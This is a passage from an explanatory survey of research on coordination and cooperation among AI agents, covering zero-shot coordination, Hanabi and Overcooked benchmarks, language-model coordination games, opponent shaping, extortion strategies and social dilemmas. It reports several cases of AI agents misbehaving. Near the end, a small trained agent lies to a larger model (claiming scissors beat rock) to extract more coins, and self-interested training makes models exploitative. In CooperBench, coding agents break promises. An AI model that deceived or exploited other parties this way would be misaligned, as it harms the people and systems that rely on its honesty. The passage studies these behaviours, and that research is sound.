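Two agents can be competent and well aligned, and serve principals who want the same thing, yet still fail to coordinate when they first meet. The drivers on the unmarked road both wanted to avoid a crash, but each had to guess which side the other would keep to. Research on this problem takes two forms. In *ad hoc teamwork*, an agent joins partners it has never met and learns about them as they work. In *zero-shot coordination*, the agents have no time to learn about each other, so each needs a policy that already works with a stranger.

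### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the second form with a simple game. Two agents each pull one of ten levers without communicating. If they both pull the same lever, they get a reward of 1.0 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Otherwise they get nothing.

An agent that trains by self-play practises with a copy of itself. The two copies soon settle on one of the nine 1.0 levers, perhaps the third, and get the highest possible reward every time. Another developer's agent, trained the same way, might settle on the seventh, because nothing in the game favours one 1.0 lever over another and the choice depends on chance during training. Two agents trained separately therefore match one time in nine on average, for an expected reward of 1/9 × 1.0, or about 0.11. They would get 0.9 every time if both pulled the single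 0.9 lever, but self-play steers agents away from it, because two copies that can agree on any lever do best with a 1.0 lever.

Other-play changes the training partner. It uses the game's *symmetries*, which are ways of relabelling the game that leave it the same. Swapping the third and seventh levers is a symmetry. Swapping the third lever with the 0.9 lever is not, because they pay different amounts. The agent still trains with a copy of itself, but the training program relabels the copy's levers at random, using only symmetries. The agent looks for the policy π that maximises

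E[ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ],

where π₁ and π₂ are the two players' parts of the policy, φ is a random symmetry, J is the score, and E is the average over all symmetries. If the agent settles on the third lever, its relabelled copy is equally likely to pull any of the nine 1.0 levers, and the average is 0.11. The 0.9 lever stays where it is under every relabelling, so choosing it earns 0.9. The agent therefore meets the stranger problem during training, when it can still do something about it.

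Hu and colleagues prove that if one developer uses other-play, the second can do no better than to use it too. The proof assumes that the levers have no names or positions that both agents could use to coordinate. People often rely on such details. For example, two friends who lose each other in New York might both go to an obvious landmark.

Two developers who agree to use other-play can still end up with incompatible agents. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) describes a two-round lever game in which each agent sees the other's first choice. After a successful first round, both agents could repeat their choice, or both could switch to the other lever. Other-play rates these policies equally highly, but an agent that repeats will fail with one that switches. Most people would probably repeat what had just worked, but other-play has no rule for choosing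 between the two policies.

### Hanabi

*The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed the card game Hanabi as a harder test. Two to five players work together to build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. Each player can see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. To give a hint, a player uses one of the team's eight tokens and points out all of another player's cards of one colour or rank. Discarding a card recovers a token. If a player plays a card out of order, the team loses one of its three lives. The team gets a point for each card in the stacks, up to 25, but under the official rules it scores 0 if it loses all three lives.

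A team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to identify every card it needs. Players therefore read meaning into each other's choices. If someone points out your only red card, you may guess that you should play it, since they would otherwise have had little reason to use a hint on it. This works only if both players draw the same inference.

Bard and colleagues found that learning programs did reasonably well in self-play, although generally not as well as the best hand-written ones, and that their policies were extremely brittle in new teams. Hu and colleagues measured the fall. They trained twelve agents with each of four methods, varying the design of the neural network and the random starting point, and then paired agents trained by the same method:

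| Training method | Score with training partner | Score with separately trained partners |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with an extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Other-play with the extra task | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The extra task was to predict whether the agent's own cards were playable, which encouraged the agent to rely on the literal meaning of hints. Without this task, the self-play agents invented codes. One agent hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", but its new partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

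In Hanabi, other-play shuffles the colours separately for each agent during training, so a code that gives red a special meaning fails. But a code in which every colour hint means "play your fifth card" still works, and one of the other-play agents learned it.

The drop in score also depends on how different the partners are. One published self-play bot scored 23.99 with itself and still got 20.99 with bots that differed only in their random starting point. Hu and colleagues then had 20 members of a board game club each play one game with this bot and one with their best other-play bot. The self-play bot averaged 9.15, so its score with near-copies was a poor guide to how well it would play with people. It lost all its lives in 85% of games, while the other-play bot averaged 15.75 and lost them in 45%. These averages count the points a team had when it ran out of lives.

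Hanabi scores have risen a lot since then. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best specialised methods now score above 24 with separately trained partners, and that experienced human players score above 20. The strongest language models average about 15 when different models play together, even with software that helps them make deductions and scoring that lets them keep their points after losing all their lives. The problem that Bard and colleagues posed is close to solved for agents trained by the same specialised method, but this is little evidence of how well those agents would play with partners built in another way.

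### Overcooked

In the video game Overcooked, two cooks share a small kitchen, where they cook and serve onion soup. They get in each other's way, so each has to anticipate where the other will go. Micah Carroll and colleagues used a simplified version of the game in their 2019 paper *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. They compared agents trained with copies of themselves to agents trained with a model that had learned to imitate recorded human games.

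The self-play agents did very well with each other but much worse with people, because their strategies relied on a partner who moved as efficiently and predictably as they did. Agents trained with the human model did better with people on average, even though the model imitated people only roughly. This approach needs recordings of the kind of partner the agent will meet, which a developer may not have if the partner is another company's unreleased product.

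Other researchers tried training an agent with many varied partners instead of using recordings. Hu and colleagues had already trained a population of agents for Hanabi without success, and later realised that the method was bound to fail in the lever game too. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) say that adding variety often still doesn't produce agents that work reliably with new partners. Their method blocks some game situations during training, so the agent must deal with partners who play in many imperfect ways. They report better results on several benchmarks and with human partners.

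Hayler and colleagues point out that an agent can score poorly in Overcooked because it has experienced too few of the game's possible situations, rather than because it fails to coordinate. For example, an agent whose training partner never left a plate in the wrong place may freeze when a person does.

### When there is time to learn

Partners who meet repeatedly can correct a bad first guess. *Comparative Evaluation of Multiagent Learning Algorithms* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2012) tested five learning algorithms, two of which modelled the other players, in mixed teams that played simple games many times. Each player ranked the possible outcomes and received a payoff from 1 for the worst to 4 for the best.

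All five algorithms ended up with average payoffs between 3.91 and 3.99 when the players agreed on the best outcome, and between 3.01 and 3.04 when they disagreed. No algorithm was clearly best by every measure.

The first result is encouraging, but the learners never had to choose between several equally good conventions, which is what makes the lever game difficult. No player was ever indifferent between two outcomes, so whenever the players agreed on the best outcome, there was only one for them to find. Learning through repeated play is also too late if the first mistake is a collision.

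### Language models and strangers

Hayler and colleagues used nine small games to test how well language models coordinate with unfamiliar partners. Language models might seem well suited to this because they were trained on text about human customs and can reason about a partner before acting. In some tests the model chose each move as it played, and in others it wrote a program in advance that could play either role.

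In one of the games, Cat & Dog, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob, behind a wall, has to guess which. Both players receive the same reward, 10 if he is right and −10 if he is wrong. Alice can turn a light on or leave it off without affecting the reward, or she can remove the wall, which reduces the reward by 5. Either player can also end the game, for a reward of 1 if Alice ends it and 0.5 if Bob does.

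If both players know that "on" means cat, they get 10. The opposite code works just as well, so strangers can't know which one to use. Suppose Alice uses the light and Bob guesses, and the chance that they have the same code in mind is p. Their expected reward is

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10.

Removing the wall guarantees a reward of 10 − 5 = 5, so the light is the better choice only if p is above 0.75. With two equally plausible codes, p is 0.5 and the expected reward from using the light is 0.

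Although Hayler and colleagues told the models that they would play with independently developed partners, Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, took "on" to mean cat, while GPT-5.2, as Bob, took it to mean dog. Gemini wrote in its reasoning that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code.

More capable models don't reliably do better. This table shows how often three newer models removed the wall when given different amounts of time to reason:

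| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

More reasoning helped all three, Claude most. But the older GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time, and Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, almost always did. These results come from only one artificial game, but they don't support the idea that general progress alone will solve the problem.

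### Shared training

Models trained on much of the same text might pick the same convention without discussing it. Hayler and colleagues found that they sometimes do. In Tiny Hanabi, the first player holds card 1 or card 2 and plays A, B or C. The second player sees this move and responds. B is a safe move that earns 8 points. A and C can earn 10, but only if the second player understands which card each move stands for.

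In a symmetrical version of the game, A can stand for card 1 and C for card 2, or the other way round. Most models matched the letters to the numbers in order. In the original version only the reverse order earns 10 reliably, so the alphabetical habit conflicts with the best strategy. The table gives the average scores of programs written by five models:

| Game | Same program in both roles | Two programs from one model | Programs from different models | Safe choice |
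|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Hanabi, symmetrical | 9.87 | 9.53 | 9.53 | 8 |
| Tiny Hanabi, original | 9.48 | 7.40 | 6.48 | 8 |
| Cat & Dog | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 | 5 |

In the symmetrical game, shared habits did better than other-play could, since a method that ignores names has to choose the safe option, which scores 8. In the original game, the same habits scored below 8. In Cat & Dog, the programs from different models did about as well as a coin toss. Many put "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", which matched "cat" with "on". Others treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1, which matched "cat" with "off". Even the alphabetical order of the animals depends on the language, since in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

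Hayler and colleagues also gave the models a new version of the lever game, in which one lever had a slightly higher payoff than the rest and a big red arrow pointed at another. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the lever with the arrow in all six of its programs, while Gemini 3 Pro chose the one with the higher payoff. Either choice would have been sensible if the partner had made the same one.

Shared training can also hide the problem from a developer who tests a model only with copies of itself. Gemini's Cat & Dog programs scored a perfect 10 with each other but averaged −1.63 with programs from other models. However, programs that the same model writes on separate occasions aren't necessarily compatible. Claude's programs averaged −7.50 with each other, although that average comes from only three pairs.

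It is also not enough for a model to know that its partner is identical. When Hayler and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that it was playing with a copy of itself, it removed the wall only about 5% of the time. The rest of the time it turned the light on for either animal, so Bob could not tell from the light which animal it was.

Thinking alike helps agents make the same choice, but it can make them fail when they need to make different ones. Hayler and colleagues cite a video, posted by Foerster in 2024, in which two Waymo self-driving cars meet at a narrow passage and each waits for the other. Waiting works well with human drivers, who usually go when given the chance. Suppose two identical cars can't tell their situations apart, and each independently goes with probability p. The probability that exactly one goes is 2p(1 − p), which is never more than one half. If both always wait, p is 0 and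 neither car gets through.

Developers may also train away the habits that models share. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond and colleagues describe a case study in which language models acting as drivers had to make way for an emergency vehicle. Models fine-tuned on different countries' driving conventions failed to coordinate far more often than the original models. The situation is artificial, but companies adapt their products to particular countries and customers, and those products may later have to deal with each other.

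### Agents that can talk

Most of these games forbid conversation, whereas real agents can often send each other messages. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether messaging is enough for coding agents to coordinate. Its 652 tasks are based on 12 open-source libraries. In each task, two agents add different features to the same program. The features are compatible but usually require changes to overlapping code. Each agent works on its own copy of the program and can message the other at any time. The researchers then merge the two sets of changes and check both features.

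Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent that built both features alone. In a smaller test of 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

The agents spent up to 20% of their steps on communication. This reduced the number of clashing edits but didn't significantly increase success. One pair agreed on which lines each would change but never discussed what values their code should use. Their edits fitted together, but the program didn't work. Early planning helped prevent clashes. Edits clashed in 29.4% of cases when an agent sent a plan in its first message, compared with 51.5% otherwise.

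Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failures by hand. In 42% of them, one agent had clearly explained what it was doing and the other carried on as if it hadn't. In 32%, an agent broke a promise or made one that its partner couldn't check. Only 26% were due to poor communication, such as unanswered questions.

Part of the gap comes from the test's design. The solo agent could see all its code throughout, but the paired agents never saw their merged program. Human programmers would normally merge their work, run it and fix what broke. The 25% is also probably out of date, because both models are from 2025 and coding agents have improved a great deal since then. But both agents in each pair ran the same model, which should have made coordination easier than it would be between strangers.

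### Would a common protocol be enough?

Drivers can keep left without understanding each other's minds because the law has chosen a side. If developers agreed on similar rules for their agents, much of this research might seem unnecessary. They would have good reason to agree, since nobody gains from a crash. If the two Waymo cars were facing north and south, a rule such as "the car heading north goes first" would have freed them.

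Hayler and colleagues tested a more general rule. They added a short instruction telling each agent to avoid any convention it could swap for an equivalent one. In Cat & Dog, this made every pairing of four models remove the wall in every game, for a score of 5. Showing the models examples of good coordination from other games worked much less well.

The rule hurt performance in other games. In the symmetrical version of Tiny Hanabi, it discouraged the models' alphabetical habit, which had worked well, and the score when different models played together fell from 9.53 to 7.10. In a ten-round game similar to Cat & Dog, pairs of Grok 4.1 Fast agents averaged 95.8 points without the rule by working out a code as they played. With the rule, they took the safe option every time and got 50. In another game, two agents had to cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it too long. Grok's failure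 rate rose from 14% to 30% with the rule, because each agent waited for the other to go first.

A more specific rule avoids these losses, but only in situations its designers foresaw. The rule "on means cat" would earn 10 in Cat & Dog and be useless everywhere else. Hu and colleagues framed zero-shot coordination as a problem for designers who don't know in advance which situations their agents will face. A messaging standard has a similar limit. It can ensure that messages arrive in readable form, but most failures in CooperBench happened after the agents had exchanged readable messages.

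Developers also have to agree on the same protocol. If two industry groups publish incompatible ones, choosing between them is another lever game, although the developers can discuss it beforehand. Some partners, including people, older systems and faulty agents, won't follow any protocol, so an agent still needs a way to recognise when its partner isn't following one and a safe way to respond.

Companies will probably write rules for everyday encounters between agents, because failures there lose them customers. The harder cases are rare encounters between different companies' agents that no rule covers. A method that works without prior agreement would be most useful in those cases.

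## Social dilemmas

Web crawlers that gather training data for language models have knocked small code-hosting sites offline by downloading too much at once. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth et al., 2025) gives this as an example of a social dilemma. Each crawler gets more data by downloading faster, but if they all do, the site goes down and none of them gets any. An agreed rule would have been enough for the two cars at the narrow passage, but each crawler gains by ignoring an agreed speed limit.

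If two players keep playing the prisoner's dilemma and both use tit-for-tat, neither gains by defecting, as long as they care enough about later rounds. But the repeated game has infinitely many other equilibria, including constant defection. The question is which equilibrium agents reach when each learns only to increase its own reward.

### Why independent learners defect

An independent learner treats the other agent's policy as fixed and changes its own in small steps, in the direction that raises its expected reward fastest. Suppose two such agents start with random policies, so that each cooperates about half the time whatever has happened before. With the payoffs used earlier (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for a lone defector and 0 for the other agent), agent 2 earns 1.5 more on average in the current round by defecting.

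Cooperating could still pay if it made agent 1 more cooperative in the next round. Let r be agent 1's *reciprocity*, meaning how much more likely it is to cooperate after agent 2 has cooperated than after agent 2 has defected. If agent 1 went from certain defection to certain cooperation, agent 2 would earn 3.5 more in that round on average. With a discount factor of 0.96, agent 2's total gain from cooperating is

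0.96 × 3.5 × r − 1.5 = 3.36r − 1.5.

This is negative unless r is above about 0.45. Under a random policy, r is close to 0, so agent 2 learns to defect, and agent 1 does too, for the same reason.

Agent 1 could prevent this by becoming more reciprocal, but it has no immediate reason to. As long as agent 2's moves don't depend on agent 1's, agent 1 gets more reward by defecting after every outcome, even after agent 2 has cooperated. Reciprocity would increase agent 1's reward only later, by changing what agent 2 learns, and an independent learner doesn't account for that effect.

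Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, confirmed the drift toward defection in 50 training runs. In their version of the game, each player gets −1 a round for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Pairs of independent learners ended up averaging −1.98. Such learners do sometimes cooperate, as some simulated sellers have done by learning to keep their prices high, but mutual defection is common enough to need a remedy.

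### Shaping what the other agent learns

The remedy that Foerster and colleagues proposed, LOLA, started a line of research called *opponent shaping*. A LOLA agent takes account of how its own behaviour changes what the other agent learns. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define the two agents' policies, and V₁ and V₂ their expected returns. Agent 1 then works out its update in four steps:

1. It predicts agent 2's next learning step, assuming that agent 2 is an independent learner with step size η: Δθ₂ = η∇θ₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂).
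2. It sets out to maximise its return *after* that step, V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), rather than its return against agent 2's current policy.
3. For a small step, it approximates this as V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ∇θ₂V₁.
4. It changes θ₁ in the direction that raises this quantity fastest, treating ∇θ₂V₁ as a constant:

∇θ₁V₁ + η(∇θ₂V₁)ᵀ∇θ₁∇θ₂V₂.

An independent learner uses only ∇θ₁V₁. The rest of the formula is the product of two factors: how much agent 1 gains when agent 2's policy changes, and how much agent 1 can alter the direction of that change.

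In the example above, agent 2's gain from cooperating was 3.36r − 1.5, where r is agent 1's reciprocity. Agent 2 learns to defect if r is 0.2, because the gain is −0.83, and to cooperate if r is 0.6, because the gain is 0.52. Raising r therefore pushes agent 2 towards cooperation, which benefits agent 1. The product of these two effects is positive, so LOLA makes agent 1 more reciprocal.

Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 a round, close to full cooperation, and in most runs they learned something like tit-for-tat. Foerster and colleagues also paired LOLA with an independent learner. The table shows the average reward per round of the agent named on the left:

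| | Partner learns independently | Partner uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| **Independent learner** | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| **LOLA** | −1.28 | −1.04 |

An agent earns more with LOLA than with independent learning, whichever of the two its partner uses, so two LOLA agents have no reason to go back to independent learning. A version of LOLA that assumes its opponent uses LOLA did slightly worse against a LOLA agent (−1.17) than plain LOLA did. The goal of the normative agenda is to find learning rules that are in equilibrium with each other, and this is that kind of result, although it covers only three rules.

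LOLA also worked in a small video game. In the Coin Game, a red agent and a blue agent move around a grid on which red and blue coins appear. An agent gets 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Independent learners picked up coins regardless of colour, while about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour.

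### Extortion and other weaknesses

A LOLA agent needs to know the other agent's policy parameters, which a rival would normally keep secret. It can estimate them from the other agent's behaviour instead. When agents did this in the Coin Game, the share of coins they picked up that were their own colour fell to about 60%, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

LOLA also requires too much computation to be used directly on language models. Piche and colleagues point out that the computation grows with the square of the number of parameters. For a model with 7 billion parameters, that square is about 5 × 10¹⁹.

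LOLA also assumes that the other agent learns independently, which is false when both agents use LOLA, because each is trying to shape the other's learning. *COLA* (2022), which proposes a more consistent version, calls this behaviour "arrogant" and notes that it can push agents away from stable outcomes they would otherwise keep.

The most serious concern for safety is who gets the benefit. When LOLA met an independent learner, both did better than two independent learners would have done, but LOLA got −1.28 and its partner only −1.54. William Press and Freeman Dyson described an extreme form of such *extortion* in 2012. With the 3, 5, 0 and 1 payoffs, one of their extorters cooperates with these probabilities:

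- 11/13 after both players cooperated;
- 1/2 after only the extorter cooperated;
- 7/26 after only the other player cooperated;
- 0 after both defected.

The other player's best reply is to cooperate every time. The extorter then cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 and averages 3.73 points a round, while the other player averages 1.91. Since each player would get only 1 point a round from mutual defection, a learner that tries only to increase its own reward will learn to cooperate with the extorter.

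### From extortion to cooperation

Extortion may make cooperation possible. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi et al., 2024) introduces a method that lets an agent plan across many rounds of its co-player's learning. The agent reads a long record of past play, which contains evidence of how the co-player has been changing, and learns which behaviour steers the co-player well. The method needs no second derivatives and accounts for the noise in the trials the co-player learns from.

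In their explanation of how cooperation arises, an agent that can steer an independent learner does best by extorting it, which at least gives the agent a reason to stop defecting all the time. When two such agents meet, each tries to make the other more cooperative, and both become so. Training therefore has to include both kinds of partner, because the agents learn to extort only by playing independent learners and get beyond extortion only by playing each other.

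*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) got the same effect from ordinary reinforcement learning. Its agents played repeated prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds, half against other learners and half against simple players with fixed, randomly chosen strategies. An agent wasn't told which kind of opponent it had, so it learned to work out the opponent's strategy during the game and adapt to it. Adapting made it vulnerable to extortion by other learners, and when learners tried to extort each other, they ended up cooperating.

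Weis and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten random starting points and two learning algorithms. When the researchers told the agents which opponent they faced, or removed the fixed players, the agents ended up defecting. Cooperation therefore required varied co-players, but no explicit mechanism for predicting how the other agent learns.

*Advantage Alignment* takes a different approach and is cheap enough for language models. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, derived it from the same idea as LOLA. In reinforcement learning, an action's *advantage* is how much better it turned out than the agent would have expected in that situation. An ordinary learner makes an action more likely in proportion to its own advantage, A₁. Under Advantage Alignment, agent 1 instead uses

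A₁(t) + βγ · A₂(t) · Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏA₁(k),

where the sum covers all earlier rounds k, A₂ is the other agent's advantage, γ is the discount factor, and β sets the strength of the effect. If the game has recently gone well for agent 1, the sum is positive, and agent 1 learns to do things that also help agent 2. If it has gone badly, the sum is negative, and agent 1 learns to do things that hurt agent 2. The formula thus rewards something like tit-for-tat directly.

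Advantage Alignment requires agent 1 to know agent 2's advantages during training, though not afterwards. Competing companies would have to share this information or estimate it. Part of the method's success may also come from a strong initial bias towards cooperative strategies. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) reports this bias after applying the method to a simulation of climate investment.

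### From payoff tables to simulated worlds

In most real dilemmas, an agent must learn a course of behaviour in order to cooperate, whereas in a payoff table cooperation is a single move. To study this, Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind introduced *sequential social dilemmas* in 2017 and trained independent learners in two simple video games.

In Gathering, two players collect apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other from the game. The agents mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful and fired more often when apples were scarce. In Wolfpack, two wolves hunt a prey animal, and the reward for a capture is larger if both wolves are nearby. The agents cooperated more when the bonus for hunting together was larger.

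Giving the agents larger neural networks made them more aggressive in Gathering, where the difficult skill is aiming the beam, but more cooperative in Wolfpack, where the difficult skill is hunting together. The effect of greater ability on cooperation therefore depends on which behaviour is harder to learn.

These agents trained and played with the same partners. Melting Pot, a DeepMind test suite from 2021, scores agents with co-players they have never met. In some tests, the trained agents form the majority and a few strangers join them. In others, a trained agent visits a group of strangers. In one game, players share an orchard that bears fruit only if someone keeps cleaning the river. A group can do well in training if some members always clean and the rest always pick fruit, but a visitor that learned only to pick can't help a group that needs a cleaner. The tests exposed weaknesses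 in standard training methods that the agents' training scores had not shown.

### Language models sharing a lake

Language models don't start from random policies, so they might avoid the drift to defection. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin et al., 2024) tested this with GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a model share a resource. In one scenario, they fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch, all the catches become public, and the agents talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit.

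If each agent catches 10 tons, 50 remain and the lake recovers fully. If each tries to catch 12, the stock falls from 100 to 80 and then to 40, and the agents take the last fish in the third month. The *survival rate* is the share of runs in which the resource lasts 12 months. Piatti and colleagues ran each model 15 times, five in each of three scenarios:

| Model | Runs that survived | Survival rate |
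|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 of 15 | 53.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7 of 15 | 46.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 of 15 | 40.0% |
| Qwen-110B | 3 of 15 | 20.0% |
| GPT-4 | 1 of 15 | 6.7% |
| Eight other models | 0 of 15 each | 0% |

These models are now old, and much of their failure seems to have come from a lack of foresight rather than a conflict of interest. Survival improved significantly when Piatti and colleagues prompted the agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. Conversation between the agents also reduced overuse by 21%. Better models should therefore find the foresight part of the problem easier.

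Adding a selfish newcomer made the test closer to a real dilemma. Four GPT-4o agents had three months to establish a norm before the newcomer, which was instructed to maximise its own profit, joined them. The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%. In some runs, the other agents persuaded the newcomer to take less.

### The Concordia contest

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai et al., 2025) reports on a contest that applied Melting Pot's method to language-model agents. Twenty-five teams submitted agents for text-based situations such as haggling over fruit, organising a strike, and forming an alliance between two villages. All the teams had to use the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and competed by writing the software around it. The final tests used new scenarios and unfamiliar co-players.

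The average agent scored 43% of the way from the lowest possible score to the highest. Only five agents did significantly better than the baseline, a standard "rational agent". Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required skills such as persuasion or discouraging antisocial behaviour. In the strike scenario, for example, an agent gains little from wanting to cooperate if it can't convince its fellow workers to join in.

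Several participants said their agents had done much better in the practice scenarios, so some of the poor results may reflect overfitting. The contest also used one small model from 2024 and only 14 test scenarios. The results are better evidence about how to measure cooperation than about what current models can do.

### Do reasoning models contribute less?

In a *public goods game*, each player decides how much to contribute to a common fund, which grows and is then shared equally. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang et al., 2025), seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. Agents could choose between a group whose members could reward and punish each other and one where they couldn't. Each agent received 20 tokens per round, and the game multiplied the fund by 1.6. If all seven agents shared a fund, each token contributed returned 1.6 tokens to the group but only 1.6/7,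 or about 0.23, to the agent who contributed it.

| Model | Average contribution (out of 20) | Contributions of 5 or less | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 1 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 5 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 1 |
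| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 5 |

The bottom five rows show reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. All of them contributed less than the other four models. People contributed 18.3 in the experiment the game is based on. They relied mainly on punishment to get others to contribute, while every model preferred rewards.

It is less clear that reasoning was the cause. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, and their training may have differed in other ways. Within o3-mini, contributions were higher with more reasoning, though the high-effort figure comes from a single run. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues raised the multiplier from 1.6 to 2.5, so that contributors got back more of what they put in, o1-mini's average contribution fell to 1.4. A player that carefully weighed costs and benefits would be unlikely to contribute less after this change, but this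 result also comes from a single run.

They also described the game as a community project to test whether the wording mattered. Llama's contributions hardly changed, but the share of o1-mini's contributions at or below 5 tokens fell from 69% to 46%. The two models still differed, but the size of the difference depended on the description.

Newer models differ less from each other. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) tested six of them in four social dilemmas, and all six, whether or not they were reasoning models, always defected when they played only once. An agent that wants only its own payoff should defect in a single round, so greater ability won't remove this failure, though it might remove the one in GovSim. Playing repeatedly with the same partner made cooperation possible, but cooperation fell drastically when the partners kept changing. Binding contracts and trusted mediators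 worked best at getting the models to cooperate.

Small changes to the set-up can matter more than the choice of model. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how many past rounds a model could see. Without step-by-step reasoning, Llama 4 Scout cooperated almost 100% of the time in one dilemma, however long its memory was. In another, it cooperated 100% of the time with no memory, 0.7% with two rounds, 99.3% with three and 0% with five. With a memory of 80 rounds, the average was 66.6%, with a standard deviation of 46.9 points over three runs, which probably means it nearly always cooperated in two runs and almost never in the third. A researcher who tested only one memory length could have concluded that the model almost always cooperates in this dilemma or that it almost never does.

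### Would helpful agents cooperate anyway?

The main objection to this research is that agents with random starting policies are a poor model of the assistants that companies sell. Developers train language models to be helpful and considerate, so they may cooperate without any opponent shaping, and some evidence supports this. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people do in the prisoner's dilemma and were unusually forgiving. But Llama 3 exploited its opponents unless they always cooperated, so a friendly disposition doesn't reliably carry over from one version of a model to the next.

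Further training can also remove a model's tendency to cooperate. Piche and colleagues trained models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families to maximise their own rewards in three repeated dilemmas. To keep the models from recognising the prisoner's dilemma, they renamed its moves A and B. In all three games, every model ended up playing greedily, including those that had begun by cooperating. A company that trained its agent this way to get better deals could unintentionally produce the same result.

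One of these games, Trust-and-Split, shows what happens to a cooperative agent among greedy ones. Two agents divide 10 coins. Each coin is worth 10 to one agent and 1 to the other, and each agent has private information about who values the coins more. They exchange messages, and then each says how many coins it wants. If they ask for more than 10 in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their requests. Over many rounds, both do best if they tell the truth and give all the coins to whoever values them more, which earns each an average of 50 per round. If both always ask for everything, they average 27.5.

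Piche and colleagues trained three kinds of agent from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Cooperators learned to maximise the two agents' joint reward, greedy agents learned to maximise their own, and a third kind learned by Advantage Alignment. The table gives the average reward per round of the agent named on the left, over eight training runs:

| | Against a cooperator | Against a greedy agent | Against an Advantage Alignment agent |
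|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperator** | 49.9 | 17.5 | 37.1 |
| **Greedy agent** | 50.6 | 27.5 | 30.0 |
| **Advantage Alignment agent** | 44.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 |

Suppose that agents meet at random and users switch to whichever kind earns more reward. In a population of 90% cooperators and 10% greedy agents, cooperators average 46.7 and greedy agents 48.3. Greedy agents also average more than cooperators in any other mixture, so they gradually take over, and everyone's reward falls towards 27.5. Advantage Alignment agents can resist this takeover. In a population that is otherwise greedy, they earn more than the greedy agents once they make up about 10% of it, because their gains from meeting each other outweigh their small losses to greedy agents.

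Real users can choose whom to deal with, and a greedy agent may get a bad reputation, so greedy agents won't necessarily take over. But the calculation supports the reply that a disposition to cooperate lasts under competition only if the agent stops cooperating with those who take advantage of it. Tewolde and colleagues found that changing the rules can also help. When their agents had access to mechanisms such as contracts, selection for individual payoff made cooperation more common.

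A small model can learn to exploit a larger one. Piche and colleagues trained a Qwen agent against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model, set to low reasoning effort. Averaged over three runs, the small agent's rewards rose steadily while the large model's fell. In this game, a hand of rock, paper or scissors determines who values the coins more. The small agent sometimes falsely claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get more coins, and the large model accepted this. When they instead trained a new agent against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, the new agent learned to cooperate because no other strategy gave it a higher reward.

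Advantage Alignment is not yet reliable. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play, and when Piche and colleagues tried the method on another model, Olmo 3, all three runs broke down and the model began producing malformed text. Averaged over all eight runs, the agents also took somewhat more than their share from unconditional cooperators, 44.9 against 37.1, though the two greedy runs may account for much of the gap. An agent trained to protect its principal from exploitation may still take advantage of people who trust it.

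## Bargaining, commitment and threats

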